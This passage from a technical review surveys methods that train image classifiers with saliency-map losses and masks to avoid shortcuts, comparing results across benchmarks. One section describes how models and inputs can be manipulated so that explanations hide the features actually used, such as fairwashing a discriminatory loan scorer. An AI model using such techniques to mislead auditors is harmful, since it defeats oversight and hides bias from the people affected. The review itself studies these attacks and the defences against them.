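Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9, but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits got 99.6% on the training images with squares but only 55% on the test images. Ross and colleagues report that penalising the gradients in the squares overcame the problem.

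A smaller experiment shows that marking a few images can be enough to change which rule a network learns. In one class of tiny colour images, the four corners were the same colour and three pixels in the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either rule to tell the classes apart, but with labels alone it always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the training set, but only 50 if every batch included some of them.

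### A flat slope can hide a strong dependence

A gradient describes the network only at one point. Suppose an X-ray network has a detector for a hospital tag, where t is the brightness of the tag's corner from 0 to 1:

detector = ReLU(5t − 2) − ReLU(5t − 3)

pneumonia score = lung evidence + 4 × detector

The detector outputs 0 when t is at most 0.4 and 1 when t is at least 0.6. The table shows the result for a sick patient whose lung evidence is 1.

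| Corner brightness t | Detector | Slope of the score | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tag) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 1 (tag) | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

If every training image has a corner that is either black or fully bright, the slope is zero in all of them, and so is the gradient penalty on the corner, even though the tag changes the diagnosis considerably. The squares in the digit experiment had only ten shades, so a network could in principle have used them the same way, with a flat step at each shade.

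In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied Gaussian processes, which are random functions fitted to data, and required the slope for an irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point. Their result implies that the output can still change with that feature unless the whole function is very smooth. In a deep network, one can usually impose smoothness only on all features together, for example through the weight penalty, so this may also weaken the network's response to the core feature. When they trained a small network on data with two features, its decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near each training point but curved in between, and a strong weight penalty straightened it.

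Their alternative changes the marked pixels and penalises the loss that results:

total loss = loss on the image + α × worst loss when the marked pixels change by up to κ

In the X-ray example, removing the tag raises the cross-entropy from 0.007 to 0.31, so this loss detects the dependence if κ is large enough.

Training with random changes to the irrelevant pixels works less well when there are many such pixels. Heo and colleagues give an example with D irrelevant features that each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained this way gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). When K = 10, the weight falls from 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features to 0.1 with 90, because random changes to many features largely cancel out. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining these changes with the gradient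 penalty.

### Constraining the slope throughout a region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the steepest slope anywhere near the image. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × max over ξ of ‖ m × ∇f(x + m × ξ) ‖, with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The mask m is 1 on irrelevant pixels, so only those pixels change. If the slope in the masked pixels is at most δ throughout the region, moving a distance d within it changes the output by at most δ × d. In the X-ray example, a region of radius 0.5 around t = 1 includes brightness values where the score has a slope of 20, so the penalty is large. With a radius of 0.3, the region ends at 0.7, where the score is still flat, so the penalty is zero. The method therefore depends on choosing a large enough ε.

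Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations:

- **Random sampling** tries several changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst.
- **Adversarial search** follows gradients towards a bad change, but may miss the worst one.
- **Certified bounds** carry a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and give a value that the true maximum cannot exceed.

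For the tag detector with t between 0.5 and 1, the input to the first ReLU lies between 0.5 and 3, so its slope is always 5. The input to the second ReLU lies between −0.5 and 2, so its slope is 0 or 5. The detector's slope is therefore between 0 and 5, and the score's slope is between 0 and 20. The bound is exact here, but in deep networks the ranges widen at each layer.

The paper's formulas for the approximations measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the original image, not how large the gradient is. If the score rose at a constant rate with the tag's brightness, that change would be zero, and the formulas alone would miss this simplest kind of shortcut. The method presumably also penalises the gradient at the original image.

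Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on the digits with grey squares and on skin images with a similar planted patch. They also used images of real skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside benign ones, and microscope images of plants, where the class can be predicted from the background. The table gives the lowest accuracy of any group.

| Training | Digits | Skin, planted patch | Skin lesions | Plants |
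|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Bounded changes plus gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| R4, random sampling | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, adversarial search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, certified bounds | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Certified bounds did best on three of the four datasets, although some results varied a lot between runs. The gradient penalty lowered average accuracy on the skin lesions from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch.

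They also conclude that R4 works with masks on just 20% of the training images. When they removed masks from the digits, the version with certified bounds stayed accurate as long as some masks remained, while the accuracy of the older methods fell quickly. But they also reduced the weight penalty in proportion to the number of masks, so methods that rely on this penalty had both fewer masks and a weaker penalty. When they left the penalty unchanged, the number of masks hardly affected those methods. They suspect that the weight penalty was responsible for much of the improvement in earlier studies.

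The grey squares also look alike, so a few masks may be enough to teach the network to ignore all of them. A shortcut that takes many forms would probably need more masks.

### Four losses from one mask

Training can use a mask of the object in several ways. Dembinsky and colleagues adapt four losses from an earlier method, VisFIS, and add each to the cross-entropy with a weight λ. In these losses, s is the saliency map, scaled to sum to 1, and m is now 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

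- **Invariance** = Σᵢ sᵢ × (1 − mᵢ)
- **Alignment** = 1 − cosine similarity(s, m)
- **Sufficiency** = cross-entropy( f(object on a plain background), label )
- **Uncertainty** = KL( f(image without the object) ‖ equal probabilities )

Suppose the saliency map for a photograph places 25% of its saliency on the fish and 75% on the man, and the fish and the man each fill one cell of a 2 by 2 grid. The invariance loss is 0.75, the share of saliency outside the mask. The alignment loss is 0.68. If the network gives "Fish" a probability of 0.6 from the fish alone, the sufficiency loss is 0.51. If it gives "Fish" 0.9 and "Dog" 0.1 after the fish is removed, the uncertainty loss is 0.37.

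The invariance and alignment losses differ when the network needs only part of the object. If the fish fills three cells and all the saliency is on its head, the invariance loss is zero but the alignment loss is 0.42. The alignment loss therefore pushes the saliency map to cover the whole fish, even if the head is enough to recognise it.

Both of these losses constrain the map for the original image. Sufficiency and uncertainty instead add altered images to the training data and train the network to output each image's own target, without using a map.

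In the X-ray network with the tag detector, the gradient for the tag is zero, so an invariance loss based on gradients is also zero. But removing the tag lowers the network's probability for pneumonia to 0.73, which gives a sufficiency loss of 0.31. When the lungs are covered and the tag is visible, the probability is 0.98 and the uncertainty loss is 0.60.

The sufficiency loss can also be low for a network that uses the tag. If the lung evidence were 4, the network would give pneumonia a probability of 0.98 without the tag, and the loss would be only 0.02. The network could still use the tag whenever one was present. Uncertainty would penalise this, but it requires removing the object without leaving its outline, because a fish-shaped hole still reveals that the object was a fish. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore cover the object with a circle.

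In one comparison, sufficiency changed the classifier's behaviour most reliably when the shortcut was separable from the object. The same paper cites an earlier finding by Viviano and colleagues that better-placed attributions need not improve accuracy on shifted data.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to adding an explanation loss to the classification loss because the two gradients may point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving the network stuck. Some conflict is unavoidable when the shortcut is strong, because relying on it lowers the classification loss. Their method instead alternates between training the network on the labels and training an extra layer to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the region the mask keeps.

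They trained networks on 50 triangles that pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Accuracy was 71.3% with labels alone, 59.6% with the gradient penalty and 83.3% with their method. They also trained on 50 triangles with a 9 to 1 imbalance between the classes. Masks for only the five minority images raised accuracy from 57.3% to 61.8%, while masks for all 50 raised it to 79.9%. The datasets were very small and the shapes simple, so these results are little evidence of how the gradient penalty would perform on large datasets.

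*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) builds the mask into the cross-entropy itself. It uses HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map cells add up to the class score in networks with a simple final layer. Adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training could move a single map off the background without affecting the prediction. To avoid this, Setpal and Liu subtract one class's map from another's. If a man in the image adds 1 to the scores of both "Fish" and "Dog", the difference is zero where he appears, which is correct because he doesn't favor either class over the other.

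Setpal and Liu's loss counts any contribution from the background against the correct class. Suppose the fish adds 2 to the lead of "Fish" over "Dog" and one background cell adds 1. Ordinary cross-entropy uses the full lead of 3 and gives a loss of 0.05. The new loss uses 2 − 1 = 1 and gives 0.31, so training lowers it by shrinking the background's contribution. They report improvements on Waterbirds, ImageNet and two other datasets.

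### The same masks without an explanation loss

An explanation loss both constrains the network and gives it extra information, so an improvement might come from the information alone. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this by training other networks with the same masks used only for augmentation, to make altered copies of the training images.

Their own method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for up to ten that sustain the prediction. The previous section described its deviation loss, which applies when the most important region lies outside the mask. A redundancy loss covers the regions that follow:

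redundancy loss = Σᵣ ReLU( F(first r regions) − F(first r − 1 regions) )

The sum covers regions outside the mask, starting with the second, and F is the consistency score plus the collaboration score. If the fish's head scores 1.2 and adding the man raises this to 1.5, the penalty is 0.3. Both losses apply only every ten training steps, and only to images the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75.

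One control group replaced the background with a plain colour in some training images. The other pasted the object onto a background from a different image. The table compares accuracy on ordinary test images, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Labels only | Plain background | Swapped background | Subset constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
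| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| Average | 64.2% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 68.6% |

Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that access to masks doesn't fully explain their improvement. This is true on average, but plain backgrounds alone produced more than three quarters of the average improvement, and one of the control groups did best in three of the six settings. The remaining advantage comes mainly from two networks on ImageNet-S. For one of them, the ViT, both kinds of augmentation lowered accuracy, while the subset constraint raised it by only 0.4 percentage points. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues averaged 66.9%, lower than either control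 group.

These tests measure in-distribution accuracy, which a network can also improve by using shortcuts. None of them changed the background or removed a shortcut. Swapped backgrounds should help most when objects no longer appear against their usual backgrounds, and this comparison doesn't measure that benefit.

A second experiment trained a language model to read phone screenshots and tap the right button. Its taps succeeded 84.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% with augmentation based on boxes around the buttons, 87.7% with a reward for successful taps, and 89.2% with the subset constraint. These figures are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, with each method solving one more task than the last. With one training run per method, the differences could easily be due to chance.

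### Contrasting two maps instead of drawing a mask

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, need only a label for the suspected shortcut, such as "water" or "land" for the background of a bird photograph. They train one network to name the bird and another to name the background, and penalise similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps:

total loss = bird cross-entropy + λ₁ × background cross-entropy + λ₂ × similarity of the two maps

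The most successful similarity measure was the negative mean absolute difference. On a 2 by 2 grid, if both maps have 1 on the water and 0 elsewhere, the similarity is 0, the highest possible value. If the bird network's map has its 1 on the bird instead, the similarity is −0.5. Minimising the loss therefore makes the maps less similar.

Medina and colleagues treat the Grad-CAM filter weights as constants to avoid second derivatives. The similarity term can therefore change where a filter responds, but it can't directly reduce how much the class score depends on that filter. The background network's map can also move, although that network's classification loss should keep the map near the background.

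The next table again gives accuracy on the worst group. GroupDRO, the comparison method, trains on the same group labels without maps and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, and the backgrounds of the pictures change between training and testing.

| Dataset | Labels only | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, hard version | 54.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% |
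| Spawrious, easy version | 84.1% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Coloured digits | 25.1% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 39.6% | 84.1% | 82.6% |

Much of the improvement over training on labels alone probably comes from balanced sampling. GroupDRO and eX2L were both trained on equal samples from every combination of label and background, while the network trained on labels alone was not. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, this version of eX2L scored 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. Medina and colleagues don't report results for balanced sampling with an ordinary loss, which would have isolated the effect of the maps.

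The hard version of Spawrious gives better evidence that the maps help, because GroupDRO used the same sampling there and did no better than using labels alone. Even so, eX2L's average of 66.3% had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across three runs, and a version with a different similarity measure averaged only 38.0%.

### Masks that are expensive, wrong or impossible to draw

The methods need different kinds of supervision, and some need much less than others.

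| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, R4 | The irrelevant pixels, in at least some images |
| Invariance, alignment, sufficiency, uncertainty | The object's outline |
| Context-regularised cross-entropy | The object's outline, possibly a rough one |
| Subset constraint | The object's outline or a box |
| eX2L | A label for the suspected shortcut in each image |

Heo and colleagues acknowledge that drawing masks by hand is often impractical, and suggest automating it when the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognise, such as a coloured patch on the skin. Setpal and Liu get their masks from pretrained segmentation models, which outline objects automatically, and say that rough outlines are often enough.

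Annotators can outline the object without knowing what the shortcut is. Tao and Shokri argue that it is easier to mark the right evidence than to list every wrong reason a network might learn. When the shortcut is known, they suggest removing it from the training images. But an outline treats everything outside it as irrelevant, including context that may be useful, and it doesn't protect against a shortcut inside it, such as a chest drain over a collapsed lung.

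Some mask errors do more harm than others. Ghitu and colleagues moved, shrank and enlarged the masks for R4. Shrinking them had little effect, because the remaining part still marked the shortcut. Enlarging them did the most damage, because it penalised the core feature as well. Shifting or misplacing them also hurt, especially when the masks were large. They recommend making masks accurate over making more of them. They also warn that removing one shortcut may make a network rely more on an unmarked one.

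Ross and colleagues describe a way to find networks that classify for different reasons without using masks. They train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. They repeat this to produce a series of networks, and an expert chooses among them. On the small colour images, the first two networks each learned one of the two rules, and the third learned nothing useful. The expert still has to recognise the right reason, but judges a few networks instead of marking thousands of images.

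Some spurious features can't be outlined because they cover the whole image. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, tinted whole images so that the colour usually matched the class. Cutting out the object doesn't remove this cue, because the object is tinted too, and a saliency map that highlights the object may reflect either its shape or its colour. The uncertainty loss could help in principle, since the tint remains when the object is covered, but a network might learn to ignore the tint only when no object is visible.

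The shortcut label that eX2L uses can describe a tint, but the penalty assumes that the class and the shortcut depend on different parts of the image. In the coloured digits, shape and colour occupy the same pixels. Medina and colleagues describe a similar overlap between hair colour and gender in the face photographs, where a strict penalty on overlap did worse than a softer one. Balanced sampling avoids this problem because it weakens the link between colour and class without using the location of either.

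## Whether a better saliency map means a changed decision

Balanced sampling changes which features predict the label. An explanation loss leaves the shortcut in the data and trains the network to produce a different saliency map, which it can sometimes do without changing the evidence it uses.

### Changing the map and keeping the prediction

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on loans from two features, gender and income. The bank codes gender as 1 for men and −1 for women, and scales income to a similar size.

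score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, so anyone who looks at them can see the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax that each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income:

new score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so the bank makes the same decisions as before. But the gradients are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender's share of the total is below 0.1%. These gradients are correct, because the score would change enormously if an applicant's tax changed while their income stayed the same. But the gradients are misleading because no such applicant exists.

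Images leave far more room to change the saliency map without changing the outputs. A small colour photograph contains tens of thousands of numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways. Anders and colleagues treat realistic photographs as points on a surface with d dimensions inside a space with D dimensions. The outputs on real images determine the network's slopes along the surface, but not its slopes in directions that leave it. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on the data and whose gradient almost matches the target map. When the map values are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, which is 0.01 if d is 100 and D is 10,000.

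They then trained networks to do this on three sets of small images. The loss penalised differences between the new and original networks' outputs, and between the new saliency map and a picture of the number 42. The maps ended up resembling the 42 (an SSIM of about 0.8), while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The loss would look much like an ordinary explanation loss if the target were an outline of the object instead of the 42.

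The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that people training in good faith will end up with one. In ordinary use the target is the object, which does help to predict the label, so a network that starts using the object can lower both parts of its loss. But a low explanation loss isn't enough to show that the network uses the object.

Grad-CAM can be manipulated in the same way. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three standard ImageNet networks with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the map. One penalty moved the map's saliency towards the edges of the image, whatever the image showed. Another lowered the saliency of the pixels the original map had ranked highest. The table gives the share of 10,000 test images on which each manipulation succeeded, judged by thresholds the researchers chose, and the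 network's accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Network | Original accuracy | Map moved to the edges: success / accuracy | Top pixels suppressed: success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 89.2% / 71.5% | 96.0% / 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 97.3% / 74.2% | 99.9% / 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 81.8% / 73.7% | 98.3% / 73.1% |

A more specific deception, swapping the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture, was harder. It succeeded on 76% and 88% of images with ResNet50, but on at most 4% with DenseNet121.

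Heo, Joo and Moon tested whether manipulated networks had started to use other pixels. They took a DenseNet121 whose saliency map they had manipulated to suppress the top pixels, then removed pixels from the test images in different orders. Removing them in the order of the original map hurt the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Removing them in the order of the new map did less damage than removing random pixels. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, even though its map no longer highlighted them.

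Checking a second kind of map can sometimes expose the deception. When ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps were moved to the edges, its gradient maps met the same threshold on none of the images. With DenseNet121, the gradient maps moved as well, on 92.1% of images. Averaging maps over many noisy copies of the image gave better protection, since producing convincing false maps then lowered the network's top-5 accuracy by about 10%. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface, which works well but requires an estimate of that surface. An attacker can also alter the image instead of the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog that gave it the saliency map of a cat photograph, with almost the same output. Averaging over noisy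 copies brought back the original map, and the averaged maps were substantially harder to manipulate even when the attack targeted them directly.

Zhang and colleagues warned about this risk, noting that retraining could make an unfair model look fair. They also propose using Debiased-CAM to make a network put less weight on faces when it tells nurses from doctors, as an alternative to balancing the training data. Hiding a bias and reducing it could involve the same loss and produce the same maps, so one would have to check the predictions to tell them apart, for example by measuring accuracy on female doctors and male nurses.

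### Better maps on X-rays from other sources

Deliberate deception is an extreme case. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried in good faith to correct both the map and the model, and expected the two to improve together. They used three tasks in which a shortcut pointed to the right answer in training and usually or always to the wrong one in testing:

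- **Crosses.** The network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a bottom corner gives away the answer in the 500 training images, and its position is reversed in the test images.
- **Enlarged hearts.** The X-rays come from the NIH and from another collection, PadChest. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from PadChest. In testing, 90% come from the NIH. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the picture.
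- **Pneumonia.** The X-ray beam passes through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the sick patients have one view, and in testing 90% have the other. The masks are boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways. The first two were ordinary training and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The third, "masked" training, scrambled all the pixels outside the mask. The fourth, ActDiff, fed the network both the scrambled and the full image and penalised the distance between its internal features for the two. The fifth, an adversarial version, trained a second network to tell those two sets of features apart and trained the ResNet to make them indistinguishable. The sixth, GradMask, penalised gradients outside the mask, like the method of Ross and colleagues, but used the gradients of the difference between the two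 class scores.

On the crosses, the ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUC of 0 on the test images. Networks with better-placed maps generalised better. On the X-rays, better-placed maps were not linked to better generalisation. The table shows the AUC on the test images and the IoU between the input-gradient map and the mask, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Enlarged hearts: AUC / IoU | Pneumonia: AUC / IoU |
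|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best-placed maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC, but masked training improved the AUC most and made the maps slightly worse. When the researchers removed the link between hospital and disease, GradMask still moved the heart maps closer to the mask (from 0.48 to 0.55), but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

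Viviano and colleagues conclude that they "now doubt the validity" of using saliency maps to diagnose whether a model is overfit. That is fair for maps of this quality, but the masks may explain part of the result. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital can be identified from most regions of an NIH X-ray, so a network could look only inside the circular mask and still use the shortcut. The direction of the beam also changes how the lungs look. A map can therefore highlight the right region while the network uses the wrong feature there, and Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location. The pneumonia maps were also poor under every kind of training, and we can't infer much from an increase in IoU from 0.10 to 0.17 about how well a model with really good maps would generalise.

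The study also shows that these methods are hard to tune without shifted data. The researchers first chose λ using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as in the test images. They then repeated the X-ray experiments with λ set to 1 and validation images that had the same shortcut as the training images. For enlarged hearts, masked training now had the lowest validation AUC (0.93) but the highest test AUC (0.78), while ordinary training scored 0.96 and 0.64. For pneumonia, every method fell below chance on the test images, although most had validation scores above 0.8.

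### One benchmark, four measurements

Nobody knows exactly where the shortcut is in real X-rays, so Dembinsky and colleagues built images in which they controlled it. They cut shoes, shirts and other clothing out of the small grey pictures in Fashion-MNIST and pasted them at random sizes, angles and positions onto CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The task is to name the item of clothing. The shortcut is a coloured square in the top left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole picture.

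The shortcut matches the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. It matches in 10% of the images used to measure shifted accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. Each version has 20,000 training images and 5,000 images for each of the two accuracy tests. The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the sufficiency, uncertainty, invariance and alignment losses from the previous section separately, then all together. For each loss they tried five values of λ, with five runs each.

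Besides shifted accuracy, they measured what the network relied on, how plausible the map was and how faithful it was. For reliance, they took the network's accuracy when shown only the object on a plain background and subtracted its accuracy when shown only the shortcut. A network that gets 70% from the object and 40% from the shortcut scores 30 points in favor of the object. They measured plausibility by the attribution mass on the object, and faithfulness by the Decaying Degradation Score, which compares erasing the most relevant pixels first with erasing the least relevant first.

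The ordinary networks used the shortcuts, as intended. As the shortcut got stronger, their in-distribution accuracy rose and their shifted accuracy fell. With the coloured square, the ResNet18 was more accurate when given only the square than when given only the object, even when the square had matched the object only half the time in training. The table summarises how each loss affected the ResNet18.

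| Loss | Shifted accuracy | Preference for the object | Attribution mass on the object | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Up to 4.8 points higher on average | Clearest increase | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Uncertainty | Rarely higher | Inconsistent | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | At most 1.6 points higher on average | Small, inconsistent gains | Up to 14 points higher on average | Higher for some gradient-based maps |
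| All four | Higher in some tests with the square | Large gains with the square and some backgrounds | Large gain with the strongest square | Lower with the strongest square |

Shifted accuracy improved most where the shortcut was strong, and the gains were negligible without a shortcut. Sufficiency worked best with the square and the strongly correlated backgrounds, since keeping only the object removes both. It helped less with the tint, which stays on the object, and there invariance and alignment were more competitive. Several of the gains came with lower in-distribution accuracy, as expected when a network stops using a useful shortcut. The benefits of the losses did not add up when they were combined. The vision transformer started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve, but the overall pattern was similar.

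Sufficiency makes new training images with the mask and does not use a saliency map. The benchmark's main result is that sufficiency changed the decisions most, while the two losses that act on the map changed the map most. The manipulation experiments gave reason to fear this result.

The results for the six kinds of saliency map also suggest that part of the training went into changing local slopes. Invariance and alignment acted on the input gradient, and the attribution mass rose most clearly for the input gradient and two relatives, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how the class score changes. LIME and SHAP hide many combinations of segments and fit a simple model to the resulting scores. If the network had fully switched to the object, the attribution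 mass should have risen clearly for these three methods too.

### When every other measure improved

The hardest result to interpret comes from the ResNet18 trained with all four losses on images where the square matched the item 95% of the time. Its shifted accuracy rose, and it did better when shown only the object and worse when shown only the square. Its maps also moved substantially towards the object, but the degradation score fell across the different kinds of map.

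Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the saliency map more than it changed what the network relies on. The original network relied on the square and its map marked the square, so the map was faithful and scored well. The new network relies more on the object but still somewhat on the square, while its map ranks the square too low. Erasing the pixels that the map rates as irrelevant then removes information the network still uses.

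That would lower the score, but so would making the network harder to disrupt. Suppose an image has three regions (square, object and background) and we calculate the score in three steps, as in the earlier example with patches A, B and C.

| What keeps the prediction | Ranking in the map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The square | Square, object, background | 1.30 |
| Square and object together | Object, background, square | 0 |
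| Square and object together | Object, square, background | 1 |
| Either the square or the object | Object, square, background | 0.30 |
| The object | Object, square, background | 1.30 |

The second row is the researchers' interpretation, in which the network needs the square but the map ranks it last. In the fourth row, nothing is wrong with the map. Either region alone is enough for the prediction, so erasing the most relevant one first doesn't change it, and no ranking can score above 0.30.

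The score also depends on the size of the feature the network uses. A small square can disappear in the first step, while a shirt may remain recognisable after several. With 20 steps, the best possible score is about 5.5 if the prediction changes at once, but only 2.9 if it stays the same through the first three steps. A network that had switched entirely to the object, with a perfect map, could therefore score lower than the one that relied on the square.

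Two of the benchmark's results favour this second explanation, at least in part. If training had changed the gradient map too much, the score should have fallen mainly for gradient-based maps, but it fell for the others too. And with the strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency alone raised shifted accuracy and the preference for the object, while the score fell for all six kinds of map. Sufficiency has no term that acts on the map, so it could not directly make the map change more than the model did.

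One could test this by searching for the best-scoring ranking of pixels on each network. If the best attainable score fell as much as the map's score, the drop would come from a change in the network, not from a worse map. Dembinsky and colleagues don't report such a search. A map of the square can score highly, because a high score only means, as they caution, that a map fits the network's current sensitivities.

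### How far the benchmark reaches

Pasted shoes and coloured squares are much simpler than the traces a hospital leaves in its X-rays, and Dembinsky and colleagues say their results need testing on natural shortcuts. They also trained with only one kind of map, the input gradient. A loss based on occlusion, for example, would act on the network's response to missing evidence and might change its behaviour more. The combined loss reused the λ values that worked best for each loss separately, so tuning them jointly might have improved it.

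The average gains of 4.8 and 1.6 points are probably somewhat too high because of how the researchers chose λ. For each loss and shortcut, they picked the value with the highest shifted accuracy and reported the gain on the same test images. With five values to choose from, even a useless loss will often seem to help a little, and this matters more for the smaller average. Choosing λ this way could also understate how much the map losses improve the maps, because the best value for shifted accuracy may not be the best for the map. When the researchers chose λ by plausibility instead, the maps improved more consistently, and invariance and alignment still improved them most.

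### Where a well-founded mask helped

Dembinsky and colleagues don't reject losses that act on the saliency map, and they point to a case where the target came from physics. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to mark the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of surface movement. Without guidance, such a network tends to follow the path of the crack, where the measurements contain many artefacts. Fracture mechanics predicts high stress around the tip, so they calculated the stress field for each sample and trained the network to make its saliency map match that field.

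They compared two versions of this target with two deliberately implausible ones, which put the saliency in the corners of the image. The table gives averages over ten runs. The validation loss measures errors in marking the tip. Reliability is the share of samples, taken from a quite different experiment, in which the network marked exactly one connected area. The last column is a deletion score. Lower is better for both the loss and the deletion score.

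| Target for the map | Validation loss | Reliability | Deletion score: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| High-stress area, graded | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 / 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 / 0.60 |

Both stress targets lowered the validation loss and made the maps more faithful by the deletion test. This is the best evidence here that a loss on the map can improve the map and the model together. But only the all-or-nothing version improved reliability. The graded version had the lowest reliability, though its runs varied widely, and reliability doesn't measure whether the marked area is in the right place. When trained on the corner targets, the network moved its maps towards the corners, though it matched them less closely than it matched the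 stress fields, and it marked the cracks no worse than without guidance. The deletion score got worse, so in this case the faithfulness test did detect the false maps.

Talies and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks have a theory of where the evidence should be. Masks from standard segmentation models are easier to get, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that they can be imprecise enough to hurt performance, and proposes learning the masks together with the classifier.

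The benchmark's four losses come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which found larger benefits. *VisFIS* trained networks to answer questions about pictures, using human marks for the relevant objects. The combined loss raised accuracy on shifted data by up to 4.7 points over both training without marks and the best earlier method. Random marks did not produce this gain. That control was necessary because Shrestha and colleagues had found that previous methods improved accuracy even with random marks.

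Ying and colleagues also compared individual predictions and found that those with plausible maps were more often correct only if the maps were faithful as well. Their behavioural checks measured a network's accuracy on the relevant objects alone, its uncertainty without them, and its stability when irrelevant objects changed. These measures did not predict the network's accuracy under distribution shift any better than its in-distribution accuracy did.

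## What faithful explanations cost in accuracy and computing

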